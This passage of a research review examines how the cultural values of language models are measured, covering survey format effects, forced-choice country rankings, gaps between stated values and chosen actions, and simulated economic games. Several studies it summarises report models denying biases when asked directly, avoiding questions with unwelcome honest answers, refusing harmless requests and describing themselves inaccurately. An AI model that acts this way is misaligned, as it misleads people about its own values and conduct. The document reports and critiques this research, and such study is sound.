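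Asking for two or three sentences of reasons had by far the largest effect, though not on every dimension. It shifted ratings on indulgence by 0.487 but on power distance by only 0.015. The exact size of the 0.770 effect is hard to interpret. With equal groups, the printed formula cannot exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figure must come from unequal groups, a longer scale or an unweighted difference. Unequal groups would be a problem, because the formula then gives a result above zero even when there is no effect. For example, if 80 per cent of the ratings come from one condition and both averages are 0.5, the result is |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.3. The significance tests avoid this problem because the shuffling kept the group sizes fixed.

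Some of the changes could also reasonably lead to different answers. The hiring manager in the prompt worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could well make a forward-looking letter more attractive. People also sometimes change their judgment when they have to justify it, so a shift after giving reasons is not necessarily noise. It is harder to justify a different answer on a six-point scale, but the effect of that change was small.

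Even so, an indirect measure was unstable in much the same way as the survey questions, so avoiding direct questions does not by itself make the results stable. The hiring task also lacks data on which cover letters recruiters in Japan or Nigeria prefer. Without that data, even perfectly stable ratings would show only which letters a model rates highly, not how well it aligns with a culture.

### From a few dimensions to the rest

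Researchers sometimes measure alignment on a few issues and then describe a model as aligned with a culture in general. To test this inference, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model complete Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They grouped countries with similar scores, first using all six of the survey's dimensions and then using every smaller selection of them. If a few dimensions predict the rest, one or two should produce nearly the same groups as all six.

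They measured the agreement between two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of countries that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance, so that 0 is the score expected from random grouping and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was close to chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 once the selection included most of the dimensions.

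The same happened with the scores of real countries, so the result is not peculiar to models. It is also unsurprising, because there would be little point in measuring both power distance and indulgence if one predicted the other. A country can resemble its neighbour on one and differ sharply on the other. Consistency also depended on which dimensions were included. Including indulgence made the human groupings more consistent, and including masculinity made them less so. For the models, uncertainty avoidance increased consistency and long-term orientation reduced it.

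The high agreement at the upper end is weak evidence of prediction, because a selection of five dimensions shares five-sixths of its data with the full set. Each model also answered for different countries, so some groups may reflect differences between models rather than countries.

A broad survey reduces the risk that one topic decides the result. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares models with people in 59 countries on 160 questions from the World Values Survey, divided into 11 equally weighted value dimensions. Leaving out any one dimension barely changed the ranking of countries by accuracy. The average rank correlation with the full ranking was between 0.939 and 0.983, depending on the model. The correlation is high partly because both rankings share ten of the 11 dimensions. This result supports averaging over many topics, but it doesn't show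 that a score on one dimension can predict scores on the other ten.

### Answering as a typical citizen

For steerability, Khan and colleagues returned to the 180 questions and had the models answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They wrote one prompt by adapting an earlier one from AlKhamissi and colleagues. For the other, they used software that automatically searches for the best instructions and examples, and gave it half of the questions with the human answers. They then calculated:

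ratio = (average distance between models and people) / (average distance between people of different countries)

The ratio was 6.14 with the adapted prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best individual models had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model with a persona.

If the average covers every pairing of a model's answers with a country's, a model that imitated all 15 countries perfectly would still score 0.93, because only one pairing in 15 would have a distance of zero. But 6.14 is implausibly far above that. The typical gap between countries is 0.16, so a score of 6.14 would put the models' answers almost the full length of the scale (1.0) away from people's on each question. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away. A mismatch in how the two sets of answers were scaled,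 or in how refusals were counted, may have inflated the score.

The ratio for the optimised prompt, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.31 per question, is more credible, but a real person might score no better. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the human data in the comparison are country averages, a randomly chosen citizen would be about 0.3 away from her own country's average, because she has to tick one box while the average falls between boxes. A model that gives one answer per question is limited in the same way. Averaging over many personas, as Abels and colleagues did, removes this limitation.

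### Ranking lives by country

Sometimes the answer options alone decide the result. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that large models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models grow. They ask a model to choose between two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", by answering only "A" or "B". They repeat each comparison ten times in each order, then fit numerical values, or utilities, to explain the choices. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for a model answering at random.

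To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

*U*(*N*) is the utility of *N* lives, and the constants *a* and *b* differ between countries. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. If two countries share *a* = 1 and their *b* values differ by 2.3, the rate is ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life by this method. It also valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases deeply ingrained, and note that the same model may deny them when asked directly.

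Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. For every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, they asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or the other. With a four-point scale that had no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. With a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. A researcher could therefore report either a national hierarchy or perfect equality, depending on which scale they chose. This is one reason Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

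The conference version of *Utility Engineering* does not cite this experiment, but an appendix gives a different account of indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models have no strong preference, they often answer "A" (or, for some models, "B") regardless of the order of the outcomes. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picked the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict choices better. On this account, a forced choice can already register indifference, so a preference between countries that remains after averaging must reflect something other than indifference.

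Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software tasks. In all of these checks the model still had to choose one of the options, so they do not answer Khan and colleagues' objection. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that order effects are rarer in larger models. The format shifts that Khan and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller in the leading models of 2026, though researchers need to check this for each model they test.

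A "no preference" answer from GPT-4o could mean that it values lives equally, or it could hide a preference. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, so once the midpoint was removed, even a slight leaning or an arbitrary rule for breaking ties would be enough to produce a ranking. But tie-breaking does not explain exchange rates, because a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save one Japanese person over five Americans.

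However, a model that has learned never to rank people by nationality would also choose the midpoint every time, whatever it did in other situations. A better test would keep the neutral option but vary the number of people in each group. A model that values lives equally should save ten people over one regardless of where they live. If a model still answers "no preference", it is declining to compare the groups.

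The wording could also explain the unequal choices. Both teams asked which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model can supply its own background conditions. Lives saved in Pakistan might imply a different disaster from lives saved in the United States. Stating that both groups face the same danger and that only one can be rescued would remove the ambiguity. Until someone combines these checks, the experiments support only the conclusion that GPT-4o treated lives equally when it could give a neutral answer and unequally when it could not.

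### Free-text answers

If fixed options distort answers, researchers could let models reply in their own words. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared four levels of constraint: the survey's own options, the same options reversed, free text with an instruction to take a clear stance, and free text with an invitation to speak freely. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 personas from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, then asked them the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and the questions in Hofstede's survey.

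Asked to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, which equals 3 on the original scale. In free text, it called the matter personal or subjective.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer freely. The results for Germany are more mixed. The table shows the soft score, which gives partial credit for near misses. The averages for all five models are calculated from the published scores.

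| Format | GPT-4o, in English | GPT-4o, in German | Five models, in English | Five models, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey options | 75.0 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 63.4 |
| Reversed options | 75.2 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Free text, clear stance | 59.8 | 67.7 | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| Free text, speak freely | 68.0 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 79.3 |

When GPT-4o answered in English, both kinds of free text did worse than the survey options. In German, the reversed options did best. Across the five models, speaking freely had a clear advantage in German but only a small one in English. These differences rest on only ten questions, so a single answer is worth ten points on the hard score, which counts exact matches.

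The results for Bangladesh add little because the published table appears to contain a copying error. For all five models, three of the four Bengali scores repeat English scores from a different format. On Hofstede's survey, only free text produced any statistically significant positive correlations with a country's scores. There were three out of 100, about as many as expected by chance.

Converting the questions to free text also changed their content. The survey item on abortion offers a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". The free-text version asked for an opinion on the statement that abortion is always justifiable, which many people with moderate views would reject. Some of the Hofstede items became statements about what matters to "the Germans", so they elicited a model's beliefs about Germans instead of answers from a German point of view.

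Researchers then have to turn the text back into numbers, which introduces a new source of error. GPT-4o coded all the free-text answers, including its own. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found the coding accurate in 95.7 per cent of cases. At that accuracy, a coder would misread at least one answer in roughly four out of ten surveys with ten questions each. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, coded 100 answers and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

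On the World Values Survey questions, human and machine coders disagreed mainly about God, homosexuality and abortion, where cultures differ greatly and a hedged reply is hard to place on a ten-point scale. About 5 to 7 per cent of the German and American free-text answers fitted none of the options, while every Bangladeshi answer fitted one. Kabir and colleagues also found no evasive answers for the Philippines, and they interpreted the German and American ones as a true reflection of individualist societies. But a model's trained caution on sensitive topics could produce the same pattern if it affects answers more when the persona is close to the model's default values.

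### Imagined opinion polls

Researchers can also have a model invent a group of respondents. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale used prompts such as "imagine surveying 10 random people" on a topic, and correlated the share of favourable replies with the share in real surveys. They wrote the prompts in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, using the language as a cue instead of naming a country. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-4o.

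Imagined polls can reflect disagreement within a country, but the highest correlations between a model's shares and a population's were only around 0.4, well below those between most pairs of countries. Five of six models favoured American over local opinion in Dutch and three of six did in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. Better language skills went with better alignment in all four languages for the Gemma models. For OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and the relationship was negative in Dutch.

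The best predictor of alignment was self-consistency, the correlation between a model's shares when it answers the same topics more than once. Each rise of 0.1 in self-consistency went with a rise of about 0.06 in alignment. Repeated samples from the human data had a self-consistency of between 0.66 and 0.84, and all the models scored lower.

This link is partly arithmetic, because noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a model's self-consistency were 0.4 and a population's 0.75, even a model whose underlying opinions matched the population's exactly would reach only √(0.4 × 0.75), or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then be a fairly good result. Low scores in this study may therefore reflect unstable answers as much as values that differ from the population's. If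 instability is the main cause, averaging over more imagined polls should raise the scores.

Coding is a source of error here too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The researchers also discarded replies that were in the wrong language or lacked a list of imagined respondents. Of 300 replies for each combination of model and language, between 111 and 299 remained. Where nearly two-thirds of the replies are missing, the score covers only those that followed the instructions, and the opinions in the rest may have been different.

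## Comparing the values a model states with the options it chooses

A model that answers a values questionnaire consistently may still choose options that don't match its answers when it faces a concrete decision. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Questionnaire scores have predictive validity only if a model's stated preferences predict its revealed ones. Most tests of this link concern values in general, personality or preferences between tasks, and few vary the culture.

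A test that compares a model's stated values with its choices has to measure the same value in both parts. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked commercial models 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and similar matters, then put the models in concrete situations. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the two parts by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in one pair, the general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the concrete task is to play Peter and say which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose differently for Peter without contradicting itself.

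### Values and actions in 12 countries

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) designed the two halves of the comparison, stated values and chosen actions, to correspond more closely, and did so for different countries. Their framework, ValueActionLens, combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. For each of the 132 combinations, a language model described two actions for each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as loyalty, obedience and social power. One action expresses the value and the other goes against it. This produced 14,784 short descriptions. Twenty-seven people from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 and judged 88 per cent of them accurate.

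The model under test then completes two separate tasks. In one, it answers as someone from a given country and says how strongly it agrees with each value in the context of a given topic. In the other, it chooses between the two actions for that value. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and calculated three measures:

- alignment rate: how well the model's stated agreement or disagreement matches its choices, as an F1 score from 0 to 1;
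- alignment distance: the absolute gap between the stated and chosen scores for a value, on a common scale;
- alignment ranking: the 56 values in order of distance, which identifies the largest gaps for each country or topic.

The F1 score counts "disagree" as the answer to detect. If a model rejects *b* values in both tasks, and its two answers conflict on *m* values, then:

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*)

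The table shows the scores for each model. The regional averages are calculated from the published country scores.

| Model | United States | Philippines | Six Western countries | Six Asian and African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
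| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Despite these low scores, the two answers conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The scores are low because models agree with most values, so *b* is small. Suppose a model rejects six of the 56 values in both tasks and contradicts itself on eight. It is consistent on 86 per cent of the values, yet its F1 score is 12/20, or 0.6. Raw consistency, however, makes the models look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. A model that agreed with 80 per cent of values and independently chose the favourable action 80 per cent of the time would contradict itself in only 32 per cent of cases. The real models contradicted themselves less often than that, though not by a huge margin.

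Every model scored lower for the Asian and African countries, but the formula may account for part of the difference. If the model in the example rejects only three values in both tasks when answering as a Filipino, and still contradicts itself on eight, its score falls from 0.6 to 6/14, or 0.43, even though it is no less consistent. A persona from a country where people respect authority and obedience might well reject fewer values. Separate counts for each country would show whether the models contradict themselves more often for the Asian and African countries, but the published counts are for each model as a whole.

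The ranking is more informative about particular values. For the Philippines, GPT-4o-mini's largest gap between stated values and chosen options was on choosing one's own goals, while its gap on that value for the United States was small. A researcher using this model to study Filipino views on independence would therefore have particular reason to be wary of its stated answers.

ValueActionLens measures a model's "actions" by having it pick one of two descriptions, not by observing what it does. Some of these descriptions also express a value in an extreme form. In one case, a model said it valued loyalty in American religious life, but given the choice between supporting fellow believers in every instance and publicly criticising them when it disagreed, it chose to criticise, as many loyal people would. In another case, about work in India, a model rejected social power, which the test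 defines as control and dominance over others, but chose to make decisions for a team and hold it to deadlines, which most people would call managing rather than dominating.

Shen and colleagues also have no data on what people in the 12 countries would choose, so their test measures whether a model's Ugandan persona is consistent but not whether it resembles Ugandans.

### A comparison with people

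Without human data, it is hard to say how much consistency to expect. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected such data in *Knowing But Not Doing* for their VALACT-15K test, which concerns values in general and does not compare cultures. They took 3,000 requests for advice on work, money, education, relationships and ethics from Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote a response to every request for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions.

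Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered these dilemmas and the PVQ-40, a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people in 40 short portraits. For each model, Huang and colleagues scored each of ten values by its questionnaire rating and by how often the model chose it, then correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who took the same questionnaire and answered about 107 of the dilemmas each.

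The human correlation of 0.41 suggests that the questionnaire and the dilemmas are only loosely related for anyone, so the models' 0.32 may not show a failure specific to models to act on the values they profess. The difference between the two figures means very little, because a correlation across ten values is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the models' figure runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

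The dilemmas may explain much of the gap. In one, a mother is upset that her three-year-old's father plans to take him to a new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. Someone who cares a lot about tradition could still choose the meeting because it is the most sensible advice. If the options that represent some values are generally better advice, both people and models will choose them often, whatever values they state in a questionnaire. The average choices of people and models were in fact almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99.

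The human figure also appears to come from the group's average scores. It shows whether the values Americans rate highly are also the ones they choose most often, but not whether an individual who rates tradition higher than her neighbours do is more likely to choose it. A cultural test needs to make this second comparison between countries instead of individuals. If a model's Nigerian persona rates tradition higher than its German persona does, the Nigerian persona should also choose tradition more often.

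The dilemmas would be a poor tool for comparing models, since the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but some of that spread is noise. Each person gave about 107 answers, so the margin of error on a value they chose 10 per cent of the time is roughly six percentage points either way.

### What people's attitudes predict

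Psychologists have long known that people's general attitudes predict particular acts poorly, and that more specific questions predict them better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic findings. Broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. The intention to do something specific correlates with doing it at about 0.47, according to Armitage and Conner's 2001 meta-analysis of research on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory holds that a person's attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intention, which then leads to the act. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that someone with an above-average intention has about a 66 per cent chance of above-average behaviour. At 0.20, the chance is 56 per cent.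 A question about recycling glass next week measures an intention, while a question about the importance of nature measures something closer to a broad trait.

By this standard, we would not expect how highly a model rates tradition to predict its advice on a particular family quarrel very accurately. The rating might better predict an average over many kinds of advice.

### Allowing a model not to choose

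The size of the gap also depends on whether the model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models, using 16 values that AI developers have set for their systems, such as truthfulness and privacy, rather than cultural values. The stated ranking came from asking each model which value should take priority in every possible pair. The revealed ranking came from the model's choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, with every choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

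When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer that two values were equal or that it depends, and left those answers out of the stated ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and also rose for most other models, probably because the neutral options removed noise from arbitrary picks.

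Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, lowering the correlation to about zero or below for many models. These low correlations don't show that the models' choices contradicted their stated values, because many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, and the researchers dropped these too. If a model is neutral in 95 per cent of cases, only 150 dilemmas remain to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. The remaining dilemmas are also likely to be unusual, with one action clearly better for reasons that have little to do with the model's general priorities.

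The higher correlation describes only the comparisons in which a model gave a firm answer, and between 48 and 100 per cent of the models' stated comparisons were neutral. A researcher who reports a correlation of 0.7 should also report how many answers it is based on. The neutral answers can also be informative, as they were when GPT-4o declined to rank lives by country. If a model says "it depends" when answering as a German but takes a firm position when answering as an Egyptian, that difference may matter more than either ranking.

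### Two studies that find self-reports uninformative

Questionnaires may fail because researchers designed them for people. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questions about habits that matter in language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These traits describe something like personality rather than culture.

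Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, so it cannot explain a result this low. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

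With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are uncertain, and even the interval for verbosity includes zero, though the average is more reliable. Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason for caution in cultural studies that use one model to code another's answers, because both models may reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

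*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight open models expressed the ten Schwartz values in a questionnaire and in the replies they were likely to give users. The study used 104 real requests, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked some of these replies to particular values by finding which people identified with the replies. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it gave to the replies linked with that value.

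The ranking of values from the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.74 with the ranking from its shorter version, but at only 0.31 with the ranking from the replies. Song and colleagues attribute the agreement between questionnaires partly to items whose purpose is obvious. A portrait of someone who thinks it important to follow customs is clearly about tradition, so a model can recognise the value and give a consistent, socially acceptable answer. When the researchers reworded the items to hide their purpose, the answers became less consistent. High reliability in a questionnaire may therefore show only that a model can recognise what the items are about.

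Questionnaires did predict which replies people identified with, so the two measures are not unrelated. But this is a weaker requirement than the one for the models. People rated how closely a reply matched their own thinking, which is another self-report, and the test was whether better-matching profiles went with higher ratings, not whether two rankings of values agreed.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

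Kocielnik and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly looked for the link where it was least likely to appear. They used four tasks with 11 models: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model gives in to social pressure, a test of honesty about its own confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. They varied three conditions:

- the questions, which covered either the Big Five (a standard set of broad personality traits) or the model's attitudes and intentions towards the task;
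- the setting, with the questions and the task in one conversation or in separate ones;
- the source of variation, either settings such as temperature or a set of 30 personas.

The correlations compare repeated runs of the same model. A positive correlation means that runs with a stronger stated intention tend to show behavior that matches it. The table gives the results for specific questions without personas.

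| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without implicit bias, the average in a single conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The Big Five personality traits predicted almost nothing. Asking a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game is therefore much more useful than asking whether it is cautious.

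The correlation for social pressure disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, because the models' behaviour changed. The models answered the questions similarly in both settings, but how often a model gave in to pressure in one setting did not predict how often it did so in the other. Having the questions in the same conversation had evidently influenced what the model did next. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations.

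On implicit bias, a model consistently gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it reported a stronger intention to be unbiased, so a reader who trusted the stated intention would draw the wrong conclusion. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal.

These results conflict with the negative studies less than they appear to, because Contreras and Song and colleagues measured fairly general traits or values and did not put the questionnaire in the same conversation as the behaviour. Surveys of cultural values usually have the same two disadvantages. They ask broad questions, such as "How important is tradition in your life?", and users later ask for advice in separate conversations. A more promising item would ask what the model would recommend to a Jordanian user who is considering a care home for his father.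 Kocielnik and colleagues did not test cultural items, so this idea needs its own experiment.

### Do personas change choices?

Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but did not have a corresponding effect on behaviour. Song and colleagues similarly found that demographic personas moved questionnaire answers in the directions seen in people but did not move the probabilities of the replies in the same way. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions and told it to follow the ranking strictly. This rarely improved the match between stated values and choices, and made it worse for Claude models.

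In the VALACT-15K dilemmas, though, a persona with a named value worked quite well. Four models identified the option that expressed a given value 89 per cent of the time. When they had to answer as someone who strongly holds that value, the largest average drop in accuracy was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can evidently act on a value if the prompt names it and one of the options clearly expresses it. A persona that gives only a nationality requires the model to work out which values matter and how they apply, which may be why its choices don't match the values it states. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of persona on the same choices. Experiments that put cultural personas into economic games test the link between stated values and choices more directly.

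### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the cover-letter test and all the studies of values above, models do not have to carry out the options they pick. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (August 2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such choices are still hypothetical. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required each model to start on the task it chose. The study concerns preferences between tasks, not cultural values.

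In one experiment, a model chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius, and then completed the one it chose. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided those to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so models would choose a similar question without this feature about 86 per cent of the time. They also avoided ethical judgments and were slightly less likely to choose culturally specific questions.

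That last result suggests that a model with some freedom over what to work on may avoid many questions about values, because they are ethical, culturally specific and likely to have unwelcome answers. A survey that requires an answer to every item cannot detect this avoidance. However, all the questions were in English, and the effect of cultural specificity was small.

When a model has to do the task it chooses, researchers can observe what it does as well as what it chooses. It is less clear that the model has anything at stake. Eighty conversions take a person time and patience, but Wang and colleagues measure a model's effort by the length of its output, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. For professional tasks, they also stopped the model after 300 tokens (word fragments), without telling it in advance. They did not ask the models to state their preferences separately or to choose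 between the same options without doing the work, so the experiment cannot show whether having to do the work changes what a model chooses.

A cultural version could have a model choose between two pieces of advice for a user in a named country. Some runs would stop at the choice, and others would continue to a full reply. Human raters from that country could then judge whether the reply expresses the value the model chose and whether people there would give that advice.

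## Economic games played by agents with cultural profiles

Shen and colleagues had no record of what people in their 12 countries would choose. Economic games provide such a record for some populations. Since the 1990s, researchers have had people in many societies play a few standard games for real money. If a model with the cultural profile of one of these societies plays the same game, researchers can compare its choices with the ones people there made.

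### Three games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, so one who rejects a low offer is giving up money to punish unfairness. A proposer may offer half because it is fair or because the partner might reject less, and comparing a society's offers in the two games helps to separate these motives.

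In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, gave language models a version with three players, who each either contribute 10 units or keep them:

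payoff = *r* × (total contributions) / 3 − (own contribution)

Here *r* is the multiplication factor. With *r* = 2, the payoffs are:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 1 | −3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A player earns 3.33 more by not contributing, whatever the others do. Yet all three earn 10 if everyone contributes and nothing if no one does. Raising *r* to 2.9 cuts the gain from not contributing to 0.33, and lowering *r* to 1.1 increases it to 6.33.

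### What people did

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, report the results of economic games played in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about 25 to nearly 60 per cent of the money, and no society behaved as pure self-interest predicts. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family.

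*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) studied public goods games among students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could pay to reduce other players' earnings. Average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial" punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. A model could therefore match a city's average contributions but punish differently from its residents.

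Both benchmarks have limits as reference populations. Students in Athens are not representative of Greeks in general, and samples from small societies are often tiny. For example, the published rejection rate for the Machiguenga of Peru, 4.8 per cent, corresponds to one rejection in 21 offers.

### Agents built from web pages

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tried to simulate non-WEIRD societies with a language model. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most participants in behavioural research but only a small minority of humanity. They built "synthetic cultural agents" for the Machiguenga and five other groups: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Aché of Paraguay and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

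For each tribe, their software searched Google for the tribe's characteristics, split the resulting pages into passages and selected the most relevant ones. GPT-4 condensed these into a profile covering topics such as the economy, kinship and values. GPT-3.5 then received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe. Outsiders wrote most of the source material, for outlets such as Wikipedia and National Geographic.

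In both games the agent had $10, which the prompt equated with a day's work. It answered yes or no to each of eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, 100 times each. No second player took part, so the responder reacted to a hypothetical offer and the proposer never learned whether its offer was accepted. These were single answers to a described game, like the dilemmas in studies of stated and chosen values. González Bonorino and colleagues also asked the Aché agent whether it would swap one food for another, to test whether owning a thing makes it seem more valuable, but only as a demonstration.

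They conclude that the agents' behaviour qualitatively resembles that of real people. Their tables offer little support for this, especially in the dictator game. Across all six groups, the agents agreed to fewer than 3 per cent of the splits, and to an equal split only 13 times in 600. A person playing the dictator has to choose some division of the money, so an agent that refuses nearly every split has not made a choice that researchers can compare with a human one.

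The prompt's wording probably contributed, because an experimenter proposes that the agent give "at most" a certain amount. A refusal could mean that the amount is too high, that it is too low, or that the agent would rather decide for itself. The paper describes the Yanomami agent as close to pure self-interest because it agreed to only four splits in 1,100. But a purely selfish dictator would agree to give nothing, and this agent refused that split 99 times in 100.

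For the three societies with human data, the agents nearly reversed the human pattern. Real Hadza gave the least, 20 to 30 per cent on average, and their most common gift was between nothing and 10 per cent. The Tsimané and Orma most often gave half. Yet the Hadza agent agreed to give nothing in only 7 per cent of its answers, compared with 11 per cent for the Orma agent and 21 per cent for the Tsimané agent. The Hadza agent was probably following descriptions of the Hadza that stress their strong ethic of sharing, whereas real Hadza kept most of the money when they could give anonymously. A profile can therefore reproduce a society's stated values but predict its behaviour badly.

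The agents gave more usable answers in the ultimatum game. The table compares these answers with the human rejection rates quoted in the paper. Low offers are those of 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

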